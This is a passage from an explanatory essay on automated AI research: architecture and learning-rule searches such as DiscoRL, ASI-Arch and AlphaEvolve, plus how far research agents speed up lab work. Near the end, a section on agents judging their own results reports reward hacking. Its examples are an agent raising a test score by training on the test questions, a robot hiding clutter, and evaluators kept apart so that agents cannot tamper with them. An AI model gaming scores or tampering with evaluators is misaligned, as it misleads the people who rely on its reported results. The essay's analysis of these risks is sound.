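| Training without human data | People | People: two rewards, one for each network | People, with real data |

In-context learning and the shared workspace are the best evidence so far against the view that people must understand a missing method before a machine can have it. Both are general methods that appeared without anyone identifying the gap they filled, because they helped with a broad objective that doesn't mention them. The orbit study suggests that networks find such methods only when the objective rewards them.

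People remain hardest to replace in judging the result, but their judgement also limits what they can discover. Researchers recognised rotations, pointers and workspaces in networks partly because they already knew these ideas. If a network had learned a method unlike any that people know, researchers might see no order in its weights.

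## What automated search has found in network designs and learning rules

In most architecture searches, the program repeatedly keeps the designs that do best in the evaluator's tests and changes them to produce new candidates. The same process can also search for learning rules.

Someone could apply this to the digit reader by allowing one to ten hidden layers, five widths and three choices of the function $f$, which makes 150 designs. The program trains a few of them, tests each on unseen digits, keeps the best two, changes one choice in each, and repeats. It may well find a better digit reader than its owner would have picked, but it will never find attention, because that isn't among the 150 designs.

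### From a menu of layers to basic arithmetic

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others. It chose the settings of an image network layer by layer and received more reward when that network was more accurate. The search tested 12,800 designs, using up to 800 graphics processors at once, and the best roughly matched the leading human designs of the time.

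Three years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the strategy for choosing designs contributed to such searches by picking designs at random from the spaces that leading methods had searched. Random search did at least as well as those methods on a language test and came close on an image test.

Random search can find a good design for the same reason that a weak model can solve a problem if it gets enough attempts. If 5% of the designs in a space are good, 60 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Good designs were common because researchers had filled their search spaces with parts they already knew to work, so much of the credit belonged to them.

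In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google went to the other extreme with AutoML-Zero, which searches over short programs. Each program has three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. All three start empty, and the search fills them from a list of about 65 mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list doesn't include layers or backpropagation. In each round, the search takes a random handful of programs, copies the best one with a small random change, and discards the oldest program in the population.

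On simple image problems with two possible answers, AutoML-Zero found linear models, then a network with a hidden layer trained by gradient descent, along with refinements such as averaging the weights over time. Random search was impractical because an acceptable program could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$. These results are good evidence that a search can assemble a learning rule from parts that don't contain one. But the problems were tiny, and people already knew the main ideas it found.

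These results suggest checking whether random candidates from the same space would have done nearly as well as a claimed discovery, whether the discovery still helps in larger systems, and whether it gives a system a new capability or only makes an existing one more efficient or accurate.

### A learning rule in the form of a network

The *Nature* paper *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) explains how a machine at Google DeepMind discovered a learning rule for reinforcement learning.

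People normally write such rules as formulas. DQN, a well-known example, trains a network to estimate the total reward $Q$ that each action will eventually bring. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target made of the reward just received, $r$, and the best estimate for the next situation, reduced a little by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\max_a Q(\text{next situation},a)$$

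If the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 10.9.

DiscoRL replaces the formula with a second network, which *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) calls the teacher. The teacher reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs two kinds of target, one for the probability of each action and one for the agent's predictions. The agent adjusts its weights to get closer to both. Nobody decides in advance what these predictions mean. In Gaspard's set-up, they are a list of 600 numbers.

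The teacher starts with random weights and improves by gradient descent. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and only left earns a reward, of 1. It goes left. A very simple teacher with a single weight $\eta$ responds to the reward by setting the target for left at $0.5+\eta$, and the agent moves halfway there. Its new probability of going left, which is also its expected reward $J$, is

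$$J=0.5+0.5\,\eta$$

Raising $\eta$ raises $J$, so training raises $\eta$. A teacher that began at $\eta=-0.2$ would discourage rewarded actions at first, but would come to encourage them as training went on. The real teacher has far more weights, and training calculates how each one affects $J$ by working back through the agent's updates.

Hundreds of agents can learn in parallel this way, each in its own environment but all with the same teacher. According to Gaspard, each of DeepMind's agents ran for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, and the search for the final rule used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours.

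DeepMind first ran the search on 57 Atari games. It tested the resulting rule, Disco57, on two unfamiliar collections: ProcGen, whose games generate new levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Luo (2026) reports in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that Disco103 surpassed PPO, a standard human-designed rule, and achieved leading results on Atari and ProcGen. Because the search had used those games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are a better test of whether the rule is general. Oh and colleagues report that Disco103 also did well on these three, even though their observations and actions were very different.

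The teacher also developed its own uses for its parts. Some of the agents' predictions came to anticipate large rewards, or how undecided the agent would later be between actions. The teacher has a memory that lasts an agent's whole lifetime, and Luo tested what it did. In Catch, a simple game, agents still learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo kept erasing the memory, they learned well only with multipliers from one to a thousand. So the memory helped the rule cope with very small rewards, though nobody had specifically asked for that.

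People chose the games in advance, made reward the objective, and decided that the rule would be a network with a memory that sets targets for gradient descent. The agents also still estimate future reward in a form that people designed, using 601 categories over a fixed range. In DeepMind's forerunner to this work, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had asked whether a search could replace such basic concepts altogether. Their rule learned both what to predict and how to learn from those predictions. It trained only on toy problems but still learned to play Atari games to some extent.

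### How well the rule travels

Independent tests of Disco103 give mixed results. Gaspard compared it with DQN on six human-designed tasks, using small networks and four million steps. DQN scored higher on four, including Breakout (9.2 against 1.6), while Disco103 scored higher on Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest. The conditions were far from those the rule was made for, since the agents received short lists of numbers instead of images. Still, the results suggest that the rule does not always outperform human-designed ones.

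Luo found that a difference in how much past experience Disco103 and DQN stored explained why Disco103 seemed to recover much faster when the controls in Catch suddenly worked in reverse. DQN was slightly ahead once Luo gave both the same storage.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the rule with partners that were learning at the same time, although it had been discovered without such partners. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it scored about 10 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3 for a multi-agent version of PPO. In short training runs on a navigation task, however, teams improved while the contribution of the agent using the rule got worse.

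Gaspard also tested whether people need to design the games by training a new teacher on sixteen games whose rules came from random neural networks. Its agents beat those of an untrained teacher on all 26 games he tested, including the six designed by people. In the lunar-landing task, the average score rose from −185 to 47, though DQN reached 188. So random games can improve a learning rule, which is a modest step towards the environment pillar of Clune's AI-generating algorithms. People still chose the family of random networks, and the search kept only games on which an algorithm closely related to DQN could learn something.

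An untrained teacher also provides a rough check against chance. Its agents did no better than random play on Gaspard's generated games, so useful rules must be rare in this search space. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a severe lack of comparison between methods for discovering such rules, so it is unclear whether DeepMind's is the best. DeepMind reports that the DiscoRL rule also works for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the search. The rule gives machines a better way to learn from reward, which they could already do.

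### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

Language models make it possible to search without a preset list of options, because they can write the code for a new design directly. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, which did this for linear attention.

Ordinary attention compares each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention avoids this by storing what it has read in a table of fixed size. The table binds fillers to roles in the same way as Smolensky's. DeltaNet, the design that ASI-Arch started from, also corrects old entries. In simplified form, it stores a filler $v$ under a role $k$ in table $M$ by

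$$M\;\leftarrow\;M+(v-Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

Here $Mk$ is what the table already holds for that role. Suppose it holds Ann, $(1,0)$, as the giver, and the text then names Bo, $(0,1)$, as the new giver. Plain addition would leave $(1,1)$, a mixture of the two. DeltaNet first removes Ann, so the table returns $(0,1)$. So people had already supplied a method of variable binding, and ASI-Arch was looking for better versions of it.

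In each round, a language model reads about past designs and writes a new one. Other parts of the system train it, test it and analyse the results. The system chooses which designs to build on using a score that gives equal weight to improvement in predicting text, improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's opinion of the design. The search ran 1,773 experiments with networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 candidates passed the first filter by beating DeltaNet. The researchers retested about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters.

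*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same counts because it reports the same search. The two teams overlap, the tables of results match, and the architecture search is now one of three main tasks for a more general system. So *ASI-Evolve* does not independently confirm the result. The papers also differ on details: *ASI-Evolve* describes the 1,350 as all the candidates the system generated, and gives the training length of the final networks as 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

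Both papers emphasise that the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34. These are averages over 14 tests. The search had used eight of them to choose its designs, and the other six were new.

| Gain over DeltaNet, in points | All 14 tests | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 (human design) | +0.34 | +0.71 | −0.13 |
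| Best ASI-Arch design overall | +0.97 | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| Best ASI-Arch design on new tests | +0.75 | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| Average of the five finalists | +0.56 | +0.77 | +0.29 |

The new tests are the fairer measure, because the candidate that scores best of many on a test is usually partly lucky on it. The gains on the new tests are small but positive, and some differences of this size may be noise. For example, Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, mainly because of one test of yes-or-no questions. The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed considerably more memory, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time.

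Xu and colleagues gave the system about 150 notes drawn from some 100 papers on the subject, and they call human prior knowledge "indispensable". A language model sorted the ideas behind each design by origin. Among the 105 successful designs, it traced 49% of the ideas to the human literature and 45% to the system's own experiments, and classed 7% as original. The best designs mostly combined familiar parts, such as separate paths for nearby and distant words with adjustable gates between them.

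If the first paper's account of the 1,350 is right, about three in four candidates beat DeltaNet in the first round. When improvements are that common, random search might do nearly as well as ASI-Arch. But the main comparison is with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search program. In 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced valid designs more than four times as often, and its best accuracy was 35.0%, compared with OpenEvolve's 34.1%. It would be more informative to compare ASI-Arch with the same language model proposing changes to DeltaNet without seeing any earlier results.

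The number of successful designs grew steadily until the end of the search, which the researchers take as a sign that more computing brings more breakthroughs. But DeltaNet remained the baseline throughout, so the count could keep rising even if the new designs never improved on one another.

### An evolved rule that people already had

ASI-Evolve also searched for better ways to train language models with reinforcement learning. It started from GRPO, the group-based scoring that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. After 300 rounds, the best new rule raised a model's score on a set of AIME competition problems from 20% to 31.7%. A year's competition has 30 problems, so the gain is only three or four more right answers.

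One of the successful rules compares each answer with every other answer in its group, puts the difference in reward through a function called tanh, and averages the results. Take the DeepSeek example again, with two right answers out of eight. The tanh of 1 is 0.76, so the scores are

$$\text{right: }\frac{6\times0.76}{7}=0.65\qquad\qquad \text{wrong: }\frac{2\times(-0.76)}{7}=-0.22$$

GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58, which are in the same proportion of three to one. Whenever rewards are only 0 or 1, the new score is 0.76 times the difference between an answer's reward and the average of the others. People had published that "leave-one-out" score years earlier. The evolved rule added other changes, such as randomly ignoring the most influential words, so it is not merely a copy. Still, its central formula is much less inventive than it first appears, and the researchers had supplied the system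 with ten recent papers on improving GRPO.

### A lead that shrank with scale

A more recent search allows a cleaner test of scale. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve GDN2, another human-designed relative of DeltaNet. The agents could change how the memory stored, updated and returned information, but not the number of layers, their width or the rest of the network. Every candidate received the same amount of computing for training, so slower designs trained on less text.

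The best discovery adds a single vector to the memory table, and this vector contributes the same information to every lookup. When the memory makes a wrong prediction, the vector changes first and the table then stores the remaining error. One agent had tried the opposite order and found that it worsened two of the three measures, and another agent then reversed the order. The idea of adding such a vector came from earlier human work.

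On the quick retrieval test that guided the search, the new design scored 50% against GDN2's 29%. Its lead shrank to 4 points in a full test at the same size, 150 million parameters, and to 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters (67.3% against 66.9%). On common-sense questions, the new design was slightly worse than GDN2 at the small size but almost 2 points better at the large one. It predicted text better at both sizes. The design therefore still beat GDN2 at the larger size, but the small-scale scores were a poor guide to where it would help.

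The results also depended on how the researchers scored candidates. When they scored only how well candidates predicted text, the search found a design that did much better on one prediction test and worse at retrieval.

### What AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine could change

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works on any problem whose solutions a program can score. A person writes the scoring program and marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change, and Google's Gemini models suggest edits. The ASI-Evolve paper notes that the changes usually stay within one function or a short piece of code.

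AlphaEvolve's best-known find is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of the code for training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training run by about 1%. The same system can search for learning rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary from the teaching site DAIR.AI, describes a new rule it found for games with hidden information, which beat the leading methods. Such rules keep a tally of how much better each alternative move would have been, and the new one changes how much weight older entries get when the results are volatile.

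The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting agent from Sakana AI and Clune's group, could edit all of its own Python code, including its tools for viewing and changing files, its instructions to the language model, and how it chose between several attempts. The language model, the tests and the procedure for deciding which variants to develop stayed fixed. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. Versions that couldn't improve the agent making the edits, or that kept only the latest variant, did worse. Much of the gain came from using the same model more effectively, so the model already had part of the missing ability, as with CLIP's unused knowledge of colours.

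| Search | Comparison with a simpler search | Larger or different systems | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early architecture search | Random search came close | Several designs worked when enlarged | More accurate image networks |
| AutoML-Zero | Random search failed | Only small problems | Old methods, found from scratch |
| DiscoRL | Untrained rule taught nothing | Worked for larger agents | Better learning from reward |
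| ASI-Arch | Beat OpenEvolve; no test against random changes | Small gains at 1.3 billion parameters | Slightly more accurate linear attention |
| GPT-6 Astra agents | Beat three reduced versions of the same search | Retrieval lead shrank, others held | Slightly more accurate linear attention |
| AlphaEvolve | Beat repeated suggestions without evolution | In use at Google | Faster code and some new mathematics |
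| Darwin Gödel Machine | Beat two reduced versions of itself | Carried over to other language models | Better use of an existing model |

AutoML-Zero came closest to creating a capability from nothing, and DiscoRL's predictions are the best candidate for a new kind of representation. The other finds in the table made existing methods faster or more accurate, but none gave AI systems a new representational method. Those gains still matter if enough of them can add up.

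### How many small improvements make a transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing past improvements saved. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed.

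Most features saved less than half of the computing, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from replacing the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before the transformer, with the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes reduced computing by a factor of 7.9.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the large models of 2023 gives the following breakdown, with shares on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

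| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

By these figures, matching the transformer would take about 15 improvements of 1.5 times each, even if they didn't overlap at all. An automated search could plausibly find that many, but they would have to affect different parts of the system. ASI-Arch's 105 designs are mostly alternatives for the same layer, so a network can't simply combine their gains.

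The breakdown is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and had to extrapolate a long way, and their total leaves a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained. They also measured only the compute needed to predict text, up to 2023, which leaves out gains from training on human ratings and reasoning in written steps. Their result suggests that a few large changes account for most of the progress, but it can't show that this will continue.

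It does reveal a difficulty for searches that test candidates on small networks. Each of ASI-Arch's first tests used about $10^{17}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is roughly 100,000 times fewer than the large models of 2023 in the breakdown used. A search at a similar scale would probably have selected the transformer, because it was already well ahead in small experiments. But the search would discard a design that outperforms its rivals only in large networks, and Gundlach and colleagues think such designs may exist.

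## What AI research agents have contributed

Besides proposing designs and having them scored, a research agent can read the literature, write its own tests and give up on an approach that isn't working. But an advance like the transformer requires four jobs: choosing the problem, having the idea, running the experiments and judging the results. The transformer's inventors did all four in 2017. They saw that recurrent networks were slow to train because they read a sentence one word at a time, and had the idea of relying on attention instead. They then trained translation models built this way and judged them by translation quality and the computation needed to train them.

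Agents now do a large part of the experimental work at the leading laboratories. There is much less evidence that they can do the other three jobs.

### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into production by mid-2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. More code doesn't necessarily mean better research.

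In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that tries to cover all of its AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where a system would also have to identify the problem itself and put the solution into use.

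"Leads" is a generous description of Claude's role, because a person still writes the prompt and Claude can count as leading a task without having chosen the problem. Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other records of the company's work, so the figure also depends on how well Claude judges its own work.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as an AI system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked.

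OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, through design, coding, running experiments and analysis, to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI had another AI system classify the outcomes of past sessions to estimate how often agents succeed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. This figure doesn't distinguish minor interventions, such as a reminder about a file name, from ideas that kept the attempt from failing.

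### From more work to faster progress

If agents do so much of the work, laboratories should be improving their models faster. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates leading AI systems, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic. METR had access to unpublished data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

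METR's main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

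Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, those using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the company's. A standard formula called Amdahl's law shows how far apart the two can be. If agents make a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

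$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

When half the work goes 12 times as fast, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would go only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this limit at Anthropic, where Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

| Estimate | Factor | What it compares |
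|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 | A person's productivity with and without the newest model |
| Survey by METR, published May 2026 | 3 | Speed of work with and without AI tools (median) |
| The same survey | 1.4 to 2 | Value of work with and without AI tools (medians) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 | Improvement of its models since October 2025 and before |
| The index with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 | The same |

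The survey figures are also self-reported, and METR (2026) gives tentative reasons to think they are too high. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the benchmark result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle these points.

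Anthropic had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and in September it still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. So the two organisations disagreed more about how to describe the evidence than about the evidence itself.

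How much of a doubling to credit to AI also depends on the method of counting. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, even though the company's models are improving at twice the old rate. In Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that in the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

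None of these figures shows whether agents have had important new ideas. The index would rise in the same way if agents tested people's ideas faster, made many small refinements, or invented a new method of representing meaning. METR's interviews give a better indication. Anthropic's researchers said that most of the gain came from AI as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, one of those conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

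### Where the ideas come from

Outside the laboratories, scientists rarely ask AI for ideas. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports that Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. Forming ideas and hypotheses takes up 7.1% of researchers' working time but only 4.2% of the sessions, and 2.1% of those in the programming tool Claude Code. Data analysis takes up 27.6% of their time and 33.7% of the sessions. These figures measure what people ask for, which may differ from what Claude can do. Scientists may find its ideas poor or prefer to have their own.

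A better test is to give agents a problem and let them decide how to solve it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with nine Claude agents working in parallel on a question from AI safety: can a weak model supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are, and a weak model can stand in for the people. In the usual form of the experiment, a weak model labels the training data and the strong model learns from those labels, mistakes included. Researchers then measure how much of the strong model's advantage survives:

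$$\text{share of gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model taught by weak}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with correct answers}-\text{weak model}}$$

gentic.news' *Anthropic*, a machine-written summary, reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, while AI agents recovered 97%. For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model learned from the weak model's labels instead, recovering 23% of the gap would bring it to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

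The agents' lead on a real research question is impressive, and they both came up with the ideas and ran the experiments. But people chose the question, and the answers were scored with the formula. Nine agents working in parallel can also try many more variations than two people, so the result doesn't show that the agents' individual ideas were better. A high score on one set of tasks also doesn't show that the methods were new or would work in much larger models.

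*AgentDiscover* goes a step further by letting the agent run the whole search. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a fixed procedure decides which earlier attempts the language model sees, and the model only writes the next candidate. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, let a programming agent make those decisions too. It works as follows:

1. The agent looks through a database of every idea and candidate so far.
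2. It runs whatever experiments it likes, and writes new tools for them if it needs any.
3. It submits a candidate to a separate server, which scores it and stores the result.
4. When the agent gets stuck, it records what it has learned and stops. A new agent takes over with the same database but without the old one's train of thought.

The last step addresses agents' known tendency to stick with their earlier reasoning after hours on a problem. A fresh agent changes direction more easily. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested the system on 24 problems in programming, mathematics and biology. They report that its programs would have won seven past programming contests against human competitors, and that on 11 standard tasks it did at least as well as every other system using the same language model.

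In a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies on equal budgets, none was reliably better than a simple baseline, and the complete OpenEvolve procedure came last. This makes ASI-Arch's win over OpenEvolve look less impressive. It also suggests that much of the human effort spent designing search strategies added little, as Sutton would expect.

Agents can make some of the choices in research, at least once someone has set the problem. In AgentDiscover, an agent decides which directions to pursue and which to abandon. It doesn't decide which tasks are worth working on, and it can't change the scoring program.

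The clearest example of a machine having an idea that people had missed is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although players had learned from childhood to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them for its own, which top players now study. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects these accounts and presents them as evidence that systems trained on reward can create new knowledge.

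AlphaGo refutes the broad claim that a machine can only recombine what people have shown it. But the rules of Go supplied the problem and a perfect test of success, and AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games. Its new sequences are also ways to play well, so they are closer to new designs within a familiar search space than to a new way of representing things. AlphaGo does not settle whether machines can do the same where nobody can define success so exactly.

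### When an agent has to judge its own results

Most AI research can't be judged by a score alone. Researchers also have to decide whether the experiment tested the right thing, whether a simpler explanation would account for the result, and whether the result matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using two questions from work that was still unpublished so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions assessed both results and rejected them.

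Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and the original authors may have favoured answers that resembled their own. Still, the split between successful engineering and rejected conclusions fits OpenAI's account of what its researchers do themselves. It also shows why the supervision project is a favourable case for agents. A formula measured success, so nobody had to be persuaded that the result answered the question.

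When a formula scores an agent's work, the agent may raise the score without solving the problem. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, which might learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. In AI research, an agent could raise a model's test score by training it on the test questions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar loopholes in several evaluators from earlier research and had to correct them before they could make fair comparisons. Their own system keeps the evaluator on a separate server so that the agent can't tamper with it, but a person still has to notice if the evaluator rewards the wrong thing.

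Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising solutions. Some were loopholes and others were discoveries, including quantum optics experiments that at first seemed impossible. Both come from a search that tries things no person would think of, so making a system more cautious about strange solutions could also keep it from finding some of its best ideas. The researchers recommend combining clear objectives and strict verification with human scientific judgment. Recursive, the company of co-author Jeff Clune, hopes to automate the validation of research ideas as well.

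### Mathematics, where a result can settle itself

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty, because a correct proof is correct whoever wrote it. Some problems are even easier to check than a proof. One of those on which AgentDiscover improved the best published result, the first autocorrelation inequality, concerns functions $f$ that are never negative and are zero outside the range from −1/4 to 1/4. For each function, one calculates

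$$R(f)=\frac{\max_t\int f(x)\,f(t-x)\,dx}{\Big(\int f(x)\,dx\Big)^2}$$

and the problem is to find out how small $R$ can be. The top line measures how strongly the function can overlap with a reversed copy of itself as the copy slides past. The bottom line makes the result independent of the function's height.

A flat function of height 1 has an area of 1/2 and a greatest overlap of 1/2, so $R$ is 2. Doubling the height of the left half raises the area to 3/4 and the greatest overlap to 1, so $R$ falls to 16/9, or about 1.78. Functions with many more steps lower it to about 1.50, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. Good functions are hard to find but easy to check with a few lines of code, and a better one is an advance however the agent found it. Such problems also suit AlphaEvolve, which improved the best known results on roughly a fifth of more than 50 open problems.

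Such a function may offer little insight. If a search adjusts hundreds of steps until $R$ falls slightly, mathematicians have a better number but may be no closer to understanding why the limit has the value it does. Proofs can offer more insight because they give reasons for their results.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Formal checking matters at this scale because a specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript by hand would take about 14 years to check them all.

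Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. For example, it will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem and decide whether the result is new and whether it matters.

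The number of proofs doesn't measure new concepts either. A model might settle a hard question by combining known techniques in a new way, or by introducing a new kind of object that makes a whole group of questions easier. The second would be much better evidence that AI systems can find missing representational methods. In March 2026, Byrnes had the impression that mathematicians agreed models had not yet produced useful new conceptual frames. The October manuscripts are too recent to show whether that has changed, because mathematicians usually show that a concept is valuable by using it in their own work, which can take years.

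### How much of this carries over to AI research

Parts of AI research resemble the problem about overlapping functions. An agent that rewrites a piece of code can check that the output is the same and measure how long the code takes to run. In one *AgentDiscover* task, the agent got a small program to run in 960 processor cycles, fewer than any other system in the comparison. Such work probably accounts for much of what agents have contributed so far, and faster code lets people and agents run more experiments.

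A new architecture or learning rule is harder to judge because training results vary by chance. Suppose a change improves a benchmark score by half a point, while scores have a standard deviation of one point between training runs. To make the difference twice as large as its standard error, researchers need about 32 runs with the change and 32 without it. If an agent tries a hundred useless changes with one run each, the best will appear to improve the score by about 2.5 points on average. Testing more changes this way produces more false successes. Lean can verify a proof by checking it, but no program can remove the uncertainty about a change by examining a single training result.

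Agents can repeat the experiments they propose, so more computing power would help rule out results due to chance. But it would not help if the benchmark measured the wrong thing. A test of lasting memory, for example, might ask a system to recall facts from an earlier conversation. An agent could raise a model's score by improving how the model searches its notes, but Byrnes would say the model still hadn't learned anything. Testing his view would require tasks that a system can do only if it has built up new understanding over weeks or months. A person has to design those tasks, and each trial could take as long as the learning it is meant to measure.

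## What self-improvement by adding or rewriting networks would require

Suppose an AI system had to give itself a lasting memory, so that what it learned in one conversation was still there in the next. It could run more copies of its network, enlarge the network, add a new network with a new function, or rewrite the weights it already has. These changes differ greatly in what they can achieve.

### Copies, larger networks and new parts

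Copies help when a system can already do something but not reliably. Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question and go with the majority. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

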